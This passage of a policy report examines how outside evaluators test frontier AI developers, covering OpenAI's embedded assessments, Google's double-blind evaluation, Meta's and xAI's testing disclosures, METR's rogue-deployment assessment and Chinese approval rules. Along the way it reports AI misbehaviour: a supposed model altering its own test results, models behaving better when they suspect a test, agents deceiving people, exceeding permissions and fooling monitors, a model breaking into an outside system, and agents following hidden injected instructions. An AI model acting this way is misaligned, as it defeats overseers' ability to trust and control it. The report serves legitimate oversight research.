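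For the first part of the work, OpenAI will provide selected checkpoints and unreleased models, relevant training data, records of changes made during training, and researchers who can explain them. This selectivity is a weakness, because if Apollo finds no bad incentives in the training data it receives, that finding won't cover the rest of what OpenAI has trained on.

**METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a model a high score on its tasks, so it is an obvious place to look for a model learning to cheat. METR can sample the relevant checkpoints and read records of the run, including records of misbehaviour that OpenAI has already noticed. Within the run and the agreed access, METR decides what to look for. This matters because its main task is to find failures that OpenAI's own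 tests missed, which OpenAI can hardly list in advance. OpenAI also plans to have METR do further work on OpenAI's monitoring systems.

As with its reviews of Anthropic, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

**Transluce** will review how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of any of the four agreements. From early December, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also see selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce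 will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

The most serious restriction in Transluce's terms with OpenAI is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Suppose OpenAI's deception test works well on a released model but misses half the deceptive answers from a stronger model that only OpenAI's staff use. Transluce could publish only the first result, and readers might conclude that the test is reliable even though it fails on the model that matters most. Transluce can at least explain whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

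**Goodfire**'s analysis, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to find and fix problems during training. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does little to verify OpenAI's claims for anyone else.

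OpenAI chose all four organisations. Mowshowitz considers them good choices, and three of them have a record of publishing research on how models deceive or misbehave. A company looking for a quick favourable report would probably have chosen others.

### How one finding would reach the public

Suppose an OpenAI engineer sits next to an Apollo evaluator at lunch, though OpenAI has not put the engineer on the list of employees who may talk to Apollo. The engineer mentions that for several weeks, the software scoring a training run gave high marks to a model that had secretly altered its own test results. This would bear directly on the first of Apollo's four claims, that training gave models no incentive for subversion.

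NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive discussion. OpenAI would presumably learn the employee's name, but it could approve the conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not pre-approved.

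Even if OpenAI agrees and the engineer gives a full account, Apollo cannot publish it on that basis alone. Under the terms that Apollo announced and Mowshowitz quotes, information from employees needs either a formal attestation from OpenAI or independent proof. Apollo might find that proof by comparing the training records with the scores, but this would be much harder if the run was not among those OpenAI had selected.

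| OpenAI attests to the account | Apollo can prove it independently | What Apollo can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | The finding, subject to redactions |
| No | Yes | The finding, subject to redactions |
| No | No | That OpenAI declined to attest, and how this limits Apollo's conclusions |

Suppose Apollo finds the altered results in the records. It writes a report on the problem that describes how the scoring software worked and includes two examples of the model's reasoning. OpenAI then reads the draft and can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for the conclusion. The description of the scoring software would be an obvious candidate for removal, since a competitor could learn from it. OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because the finding is unfavourable.

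Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and their ability to assess them. For example, the public might read that one training run rewarded a model for hiding its test results, that OpenAI withheld the scoring details, and that readers cannot judge for themselves how serious the problem was. That would still be an important finding, and under its 2025 contract terms OpenAI could have refused permission to publish it at all.

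If Apollo found no proof and OpenAI declined to attest, the public would learn much less. Apollo could write that an employee had given it relevant information and that OpenAI would not confirm it. Readers would know that information was missing, but not whether it concerned a misunderstanding or a disaster.

Requiring confirmation is reasonable because the engineer may be wrong or may have heard only half the story from a colleague, and an evaluator should not publish rumours as findings. But Apollo is testing OpenAI's claim, and OpenAI is also the one that can confirm the evidence against it. Independent proof is therefore the more important of the two routes, and Apollo's ability to find it depends on how widely it may search.

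The right to explain these limits is a large improvement on the 2025 contract terms. Apollo calls it "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. The right also makes refusing riskier for OpenAI, because an unexplained gap in a report about deception would attract attention.

### Whether this is employee-like access

Critics say that the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce agrees about its own pilot, saying its access is "not comparable to" employee-like access. Apollo Research does not say the same of its pilot, but it works under what it calls "scoped rules of access". In September, it had argued that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access".

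Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". None of the assessors had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

The messages are probably the bigger loss for an evaluator. An employee's comment that a model has been acting strangely again might never become an incident report, but Apollo could use it to decide which week's records to examine. Messages also contain private matters and product plans, so a company has reasons not to open all of them to an outside evaluator. OpenAI could, for example, have allowed searches of only certain teams' channels.

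Mowshowitz welcomes the work but concludes that it does not meet Altman's September pledge. OpenAI did not mention that pledge and presented the agreements as fulfilling its promises under the White House Accord, which does not define an auditor's access. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's claim is plausible but worries that the company is quietly moving from a strong promise to a weaker one.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied that the company was giving them "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

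OpenAI is right that there is no settled standard, but that doesn't explain the gap very well. Two months earlier, the AI Evaluator Forum had proposed minimum conditions, and Transluce will use the Forum's AEF-1 standard to document how it worked at OpenAI. Anthropic had also just given six METR staff employee-like access. OpenAI could have copied that arrangement for one team while running narrower pilots with the others.

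The argument that access will deepen is more convincing, because Transluce confirms part of it. The two organisations intend to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader access, though they have not settled the details. A short first project is also a sensible way to discover practical problems, as METR's three visits in the summer showed. The pilots will look much better if OpenAI follows them with the access that Altman described than if it renews them on the same terms.

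For now, whether Apollo's access is adequate depends on the claim being checked. Apollo has a fair chance of catching a false claim about the training data it receives. If OpenAI claimed more broadly that its models never subvert the company anywhere, the same four months of access would not be a meaningful check, because Apollo could not search everywhere that subversion might have occurred.

### What the board's committee receives

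OpenAI's restrictions apply to what the public reads. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company.

The committee has some real power. Not For Private Gain (2026), which follows how OpenAI keeps to the terms of its restructuring, describes it as the nonprofit's means of overseeing safety and security decisions and says it can require the company to reduce risks. Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. If Transluce found that a test missed lies by an internal-only model, the committee could therefore learn of the result and order a better test, even though the public might never hear about it.

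Disagreements between Transluce and OpenAI over access or redactions start with Transluce's contact at OpenAI and can then move up to executives and the committee. If that does not work, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly, which is close to the direct access to the board that the AI Evaluator Forum wanted.

The arrangement is still a form of internal oversight because OpenAI's nonprofit board receives the report. If the committee did nothing about a serious finding on an internal-only model, Transluce could say that a restriction had affected its conclusions, but it could not publish the finding.

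### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The report came two days after OpenAI's president had signed the White House Accord, and less than three weeks after Altman had called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea".

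The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that advise OpenAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required.

Their individual accounts differ:

- **Korbak** had been a contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of the way he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details. Talking to METR, he replied, was his job.
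- **Balesni** worked with other companies on a shared safety commitment and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details from what he sent them. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
- **Wang** says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported this within minutes.

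On 9 October, OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). It called this a breach of trust and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, but said its work required "a high degree of trust".

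Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals are evidence that voluntary oversight does not work, because OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. Koch and two co-authors support AI whistleblowers and openly side with the researchers. Their argument fits Korbak and Balesni better than it fits Wang, whose account does not involve an evaluator.

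The public evidence does not show who is right. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still give METR something the company has forbidden anyone to share, and OpenAI may have legal reasons not to describe what that was. But OpenAI could at least publish the policies it says were clear and accuses people of breaking. The researchers have given a more detailed account than OpenAI, though they have an interest in how people see their conduct.

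The effect on other employees may not depend on who is right. The researchers wrote that communications about their firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" in ways that had been a normal part of working at OpenAI. They are not neutral and no longer work there, but their concern is plausible, because an engineer who knows that OpenAI fired METR's contact over how he communicated, but not what he did wrong, has good reason to say as little as possible.

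This could hurt the embedded assessments even if OpenAI follows every term of the agreements. In August, METR praised the nine researchers it interviewed as forthcoming and thought talking to them had helped the investigation. Staff on Apollo's approved list now have explicit permission to talk, which may reassure them. An engineer not on the list would have to let Apollo notify the company before describing a problem, only weeks after these dismissals. Chan reports that the three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. Clear written protection for employees who speak to those monitors would make that promise more useful.

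## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have mostly given outsiders finished models to test, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have let named evaluators study their internal records. Google and xAI have often not disclosed who their outside testers were. All three companies have become somewhat more open since 2025. Google has tried a test whose questions it never sees, Meta publishes long safety reports that name some of its testers, and xAI has published a system card for Grok 4.20. Google and Meta also let METR study how they use AI internally.

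### Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model, but did not publish a model card (Google's name for a system card). On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics believed this broke promises Google had made to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

The card appeared almost a month after the release. An AI governance expert called it meager, according to Fortune. A Google spokesperson said a more complete report would come "once per model family". The expert worried that Google might not publish separate results for versions fine-tuned for tasks such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

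PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by a group that campaigns against frontier AI development, tracks what Google disclosed about outside testing. Google's first model card did not mention any. On 28 April, Google added a reference to "third party external testers". It published further technical reports up to June, but still did not name the testers or disclose whether any government had taken part.

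In August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, as Nolan reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). They complained about the delay, the lack of detail on external evaluations, and Google's refusal to confirm whether bodies such as UK AISI had tested the model. They also wanted a timeline for publishing safety evaluations of future models.

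A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI and other outsiders tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. The company also said that three private organisations, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had received the model. But it acknowledged that UK AISI had received Gemini 2.5 only after the March release.

Google's answer was accurate but omitted the most important fact, which was that UK AISI had tested the model too late to inform the decision to release it to the public. The public was already using the March version, though Google could argue that it was a preview and that the findings might still have improved the final version.

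PauseAI thinks Google's late model card broke the spirit of the Seoul commitments, and that the company's silence about the role of governments explicitly broke paragraph VIII, which calls for explaining the role of outsiders. The second charge is stronger. Google could reasonably reply that the paragraph concerns its general process and not each model, but it went months without giving that answer.

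### Testers of later Gemini models

Google reported sooner on its next flagship, publishing the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in November 2025, the same month it released the model. The report covers weapons, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. Its treatment of misalignment is more exploratory.

Google again did not name its outside testers, as a reader complained in a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. The reader pointed out that named testers could confirm Google's basic account on the day of release, even if their own reports took longer. Naming them would be a very small burden for Google. Without names, nobody can ask the testers what they saw or how long they had.

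Google's outside testing is hard to reconstruct. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists tests Apollo carried out for the system cards of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models between August 2024 and July 2026. The list includes no Gemini model, although Google had named Apollo as a recipient of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both accounts can be true, because the list covers only work for system cards. If so, Google gave a respected evaluator its model, but the evaluator's findings did not become part of the list.

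Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for involving external parties "where required or appropriate" to help "inform and guide" the company's approach. Google could satisfy this clause by consulting an adviser who has no access to its models.

### How the double-blind evaluation worked

Normally, an evaluator who queries a model on a company's servers has to show the company the questions. The company might then train a later model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate that model's score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. The evaluator could keep the questions private by running the model on its own computers, but developers rarely hand over the weights of a closed model.

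On 27 August 2026, Google announced a way around this problem, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Its partners included Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

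The method relies on a secure enclave, a computing environment whose chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Trask and colleagues describe seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, while the evaluator prepares its questions and the code that analyses the answers.
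2. One of them sets up and pays for an enclave, usually at a cloud provider. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side asks the enclave for the signed fingerprint and checks that it is running the software they expect.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions of the model or the test to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real material. It can black out secret parts of its code, provided that those parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out of the enclave.
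6. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand.

AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The benchmark organisation MLCommons had kept these questions in reserve, and no model had ever processed them. AVERI's own staff judged the answers. Singapore's institute then used private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software coordinating the test, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions or the responses.

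An earlier trial by Anthropic and the British institute in 2024 used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five public questions. The 2026 pilot was the first in which both sides risked exposing confidential material.

### What a double-blind score proves

If the protections hold, Google could not have prepared the model for these particular questions and cannot train the next one on them. AVERI could therefore give the same questions to a later Gemini model and know that a better score did not come from Google having seen them. This improves on a contract in which a company promises not to keep the questions, because someone could still copy them into a training set by mistake.

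The protection against deliberate cheating is weaker. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, but in this pilot Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code and that Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint, so AVERI had to trust Google more. AVERI knew it had not seen all the code and accepted the arrangement.

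None of the seven steps compares the weights in the enclave with those that customers use, so a developer could in principle upload a better-behaved version. An evaluator could make this harder by also sending a few expendable questions to the public version and comparing the answers.

The pilot was also a test of the method rather than the model, since Trask and colleagues do not publish a safety score. It used Flash Lite, a small model, although Google had released Gemini 3 Pro nine months earlier. Nobody has yet shown that the method works across the many linked machines that larger models need. Legal agreements and code review are a much bigger obstacle than computing costs, which the enclave raises by less than 5%.

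A double-blind test covers only a model's answers to questions. Even a perfect score would not show whether Google had rewarded the model for deceiving its graders during training, or whether anyone monitors the agents that Google's engineers use.

The method should be most useful to government testers, whose questions about weapons may be classified. Auditors may need it too. MINT Research notes that an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028. But most of a compliance audit concerns what a company did, and an auditor needs records more than secret questions to check that.

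### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI, as Deutscher reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a nonprofit that regulates American brokers. The firms it regulates fund it, and a federal agency supervises it.

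The new body would write tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. It would update the tests every quarter. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on its board, while companies would supply most of the computing power and technical staff. At first, developers could choose to submit a model 30 days before general release. The review could become mandatory once it had been shown to work.

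This would keep developers from choosing who examines them, which neither Google's pilot nor its anonymous testers do. Pooled funding would also make an evaluator less dependent on any one company. However, a review tied to general release would come too late for models that a company already uses internally, and borrowing most of the staff from the industry would create conflicts of interest.

Hassabis had discussed the plan with the White House, European officials and competitors, and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year, a deadline that had not passed as of early December. The US government has since chosen voluntary government testing and, under the Accord, auditors that each company hires itself. Neither is the shared, industry-funded body Hassabis wanted.

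### Meta's outside testers

Meta released its Llama models with open weights, so anyone could download and test them. But Fortune reported in April 2025 that Llama 4's model card was about as short as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that safety experts had criticised both.

Meta published much more about Muse Spark, a closed model it released in April 2026. It had promised that its new safety reports would cover what it found and "where our evaluations fell short". The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, runs to more than 150 pages and names several outside testers. The table shows what three of these testers did.

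| Tester | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of tests | The highest rate of test awareness Apollo had observed; limited scheming in realistic settings, but much more when given strong incentives |
| Scale AI | Resistance to seriously harmful requests, using private questions | A risk score of 20.3, better than Gemini 3.1 Pro (29.8) but worse than GPT-5.4 Pro (14.8) and Claude Opus 4.6 (13.0) |
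| HandshakeAI | Jailbreaks by human red-teamers | 9 successes in 58 attempts; after fixes, 2 in 34 |

HandshakeAI's team had early access to several versions of the model but could not read its chain of thought or use automated attacks. The team spent about 149 hours on testing, less than a month's work for one person, and prioritised sexual, violent and non-violent crimes and self-harm. Meta's most serious concern was chemical and biological weapons, for which it had rated the model "high risk" without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them. Testing those ratings was not HandshakeAI's main task.

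Scale AI is an awkward choice of independent tester because Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025 and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to run its AI work. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, a frontier company may not own its evaluator. Still, the scores do not look flattering enough to suggest favouritism. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that Meta's own scientists ran another test, using scenarios developed by academics and Scale AI.

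Apollo's result was the most valuable because it cast doubt on Meta's other evidence. Muse Spark often identified Apollo's scenarios as alignment tests, sometimes named organisations such as Apollo, and reasoned that it should therefore behave well. Meta then checked its own tests for the same problem and reported that awareness of being tested made a significant difference in only 3 of 20.

That figure offers limited reassurance, because only about ten of the 20 tests could have revealed an effect. In the others, the model showed no awareness of being tested. In the three tests that did reveal an effect, the model did better when it suspected a test. On one, it correctly declined to answer unanswerable questions 82% of the time when it voiced suspicion and 57% of the time otherwise. Meta warns that other differences between the questions could explain this, and it found no such effect in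 its tests of dangerous capabilities.

Meta's data also provide an argument for private tests like Google's. Muse Spark's output expressed suspicion of being tested in 17.6% of samples from published benchmarks, but in only 1.0% of samples from Meta's unpublished ones. The model's training data may have included material about the published tests, although the unpublished ones may instead have been more realistic.

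### What closed weights took away

When Meta launched Muse Spark, people could use it only through Meta's own products. Meta offered no API, the interface outsiders use to run large numbers of automated tests. The products also add instructions and filters to the model, so an outsider testing them would not have been measuring the model itself. Meta's strongest series of attacks succeeded 44.6% of the time against the bare model and 52% against the product, despite the product's heavier filtering, mainly because its instructions made the model more likely to comply.

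Meta later relaxed this restriction. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, from July 2026, announces API access for outside developers. This allows proper black-box testing, but not the white-box study that Llama's weights made possible.

The move to closed weights therefore reduced what outsiders could check without Meta's permission. A closed model is harder to misuse because outsiders cannot remove its safeguards, and Meta's documentation has improved a great deal. But Meta now selects who gets special access, and a long report does not replace independent checks by thousands of researchers who need no invitation.

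Outside testing can go wrong, so deeper access for evaluators will have to come with better containment. In August 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and exploited a flaw in another company's systems while the security firm Irregular was testing it. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) attributes this to a mistake in Irregular's configuration.

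### Grok's missing safety reports

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and without having finished its promised safety framework. It had not publicly disclosed safety testing for earlier versions of Grok either, according to Fortune (2025), and did not reply when asked whether a card for Grok 4 existed.

Researchers at competing companies bluntly criticized xAI. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, called its conduct "completely irresponsible", according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. He complained that xAI had published nothing about dangerous-capability tests, that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether the model had received any safety training. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called xAI's decision not to publish a report "reckless".

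Both critics worked for competitors, as Barak pointed out. OpenAI had also published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it did not consider a frontier model, and Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late. Still, anyone could confirm that xAI's card was missing. Willison (2025), an independent software developer, noticed this too and thought xAI would have to do much better if it wanted others to build products on Grok.

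Barak was right to say "unclear", because without published results, people outside the company could not tell whether the model had been tested. A missing card doesn't show that a company did no testing, and xAI's framework from the following month did mention unnamed outside assessors.

xAI has since published at least some of this information. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April 2026, covers malicious use, loss of control, weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Its introduction presents these as xAI's own assessments. The card lets readers see what xAI chose to test for, which they could not do with Grok 4 at its launch, but a company's description of its own tests is not external verification.

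Some outsiders can scrutinize xAI through its agreement with CAISI and the chapter of the EU's Code that it signed, but no results from either are public. Apollo lists no Grok model among its system-card tests, and METR does not include xAI among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, is the best outside evidence on how Google and Meta use AI internally. Anthropic and OpenAI also took part. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) outlines the terms, under which METR could use each company's most capable internal models and received specific non-public information, including how staff used those models. Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm that advised METR, says it helped negotiate the agreements. As usual, METR accepted no cash payment.

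xAI was not among the four. METR's summary does not name any company that declined, so xAI may have refused, or METR may never have asked. Amazon was absent too, although METR lists it as a past partner in piloting such assessments.

The assessment covered February and March 2026. METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

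This conclusion combines three findings:

- **Ability.** Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent.
- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.
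- **Safeguards.** The companies' monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and it was possible to disable or fool it.

METR used its own tests, public records and incidents the companies had reported to it privately. The private reports matter because outsiders cannot learn what an agent did on a company's own systems by querying a released Gemini or Muse model.

The evidence was uneven, however. METR describes hands-on testing of monitoring only at Anthropic, and for Google and Meta it seems to have relied on what the companies told it. It also depended on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible, which an evaluator could not confirm without training records. METR summarises its conclusions for the four companies together, so readers cannot tell whether Google's monitoring was among the better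 or the worse.

For Google and Meta, the report was a serious check on whether agents were capable of a rogue deployment, but a much weaker check on whether each company's safeguards would stop one.

### Embedded evaluators and auditors

Although Hassabis and Elon Musk both called for embedded evaluators in September 2026, no embedded evaluator or Accord auditor has been confirmed by name at Google, Meta or xAI. The evaluators' own pages don't confirm any either. METR lists a second round of risk assessment from August to October 2026, but it spent those months on its study of Anthropic. Apollo lists tests of particular models, not longer stays inside a company.

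This is weak evidence about what the three companies intend. They may be negotiating or have signed contracts they have not announced, and some evaluators do not publish client lists. The Accord's 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor has also not passed, so it is too early to say that the companies have declined or delayed.

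## Chinese developers

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu have made different promises from the American developers, and Chinese law requires a government check before they offer a chatbot to the public. Because the weights of many of their models are public, outsiders can run tests on them that OpenAI or Google would first have to allow. (Alibaba's models are called Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. Zhipu makes the GLM models and uses the name Z.ai abroad.)

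### Zhipu's missing framework

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) says that the summit's organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, and that their absence did not necessarily mean they were uninterested.

Zhipu agreed at Seoul to publish a safety framework but had still not done so by June 2026, more than a year after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, also found no framework at Alibaba or DeepSeek, neither of which had signed the Seoul text.

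### The industry's own commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and all three Chinese signatories of the Seoul text. DeepSeek also signed and appears as "DeepQuest" in the English version. Moonshot is not on the list.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the alliance, and according to Singer this gives the pledge more weight than a purely private one. The alliance's 2019 and 2020 recommendations later became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

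Under the pledge, "dedicated simulation and red-teaming experts" test each model before the company releases or updates it. This is firmer on timing than the White House's red-teaming commitment. But the experts can all be employees, and the pledge doesn't give outsiders access to a model or a right to publish.

The pledge also has different priorities, emphasising a model's understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and its performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. A company could keep this promise by checking that its model gives sound medical advice, without testing whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Companies set their own "realistic" risk baselines, and Singer notes that the pledge lacks the Seoul text's focus on red lines. He suggests that Beijing may have wanted to avoid looking too restrictive after its earlier crackdown on technology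 companies.

CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) expanded the pledge in July 2025. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese research institutions that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. The new version adds a commitment to international cooperation and a provision for companies to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk settings. The clause on red-teaming is almost unchanged.

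The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry, said it would help companies carry out the framework through a "disclosure action" and by verifying tests. This verification would be a kind of outside check that the original pledge did not include.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls DeepSeek's absence from this second round notable. The absence is weak evidence of a retreat, because research bodies presented the framework and its published text lists no company signatories. DeepSeek and other large companies had also reportedly disclosed that month how they were carrying out the 2024 pledge, though these disclosures are the companies' own accounts of their work.

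### Government approval before launch

Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment and a filing for generative AI services that are open to the public in mainland China and could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers most general chatbots. The process has four main steps:

1. The company tests its service against an official standard, or hires a testing firm to do so.
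2. It sends the results, along with documents about its training data and filters, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents, tests the service itself and passes the case to the regulator's headquarters.
4. If headquarters approves, the regulator adds the service to a public list.

The tests are mostly about content. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published requirements in February 2024 that list 31 risks. Eight of them concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert the state. The others include discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights and inaccurate answers. A company must ask its model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95%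 of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones. The 5% limit discourages companies from blocking everything sensitive in order to pass.

These thresholds are more definite than anything in most Western safety frameworks, but they cover only whether a model's answers on subjects such as history and politics are acceptable. A model could give 1,000 acceptable answers and still be able to break into a company's network.

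Unlike METR and Apollo Research, China's regulator can inspect a company without the company's consent and require it to explain its training data and algorithms. But the public list gives only basic details, such as the name of the service and the company behind it, and leaves out the test results. The rules also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so a developer can use a new model internally for months without filing anything.

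Companies help write the standards. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft a safety standard for generative AI, alongside government bodies and universities, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Industry pressure may also have softened the rules. Officials once drafted a requirement that all training data reflect core socialist values, which would have set Chinese companies back by months, but did not put it into effect, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. However, Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research finding that political requirements are increasingly embedded in the technical standards.

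The government has begun to pay more attention to severe risks. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reported in September 2026 that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. The same month, it covered the third version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes such updates as the regulator's way of keeping its influence without rushing to make new binding rules. The updates do not by themselves add a test for biological weapons to the approval process.

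CAICT runs separate tests, and in November 2025 it released the full results of its security tests of coding models for the first time, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. Companies register for CAICT's 2026 assessments, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Unlike the filing, these tests therefore depend on companies' cooperation.

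### Testing without the developer's consent

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, published five reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and the summer of 2026, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*. To test these models, CAISI did not need agreements like the ones it has with OpenAI and Anthropic.

DeepSeek's models did poorly on CAISI's tests of safeguards. One complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. CAISI also tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in the material they read, and DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow them.

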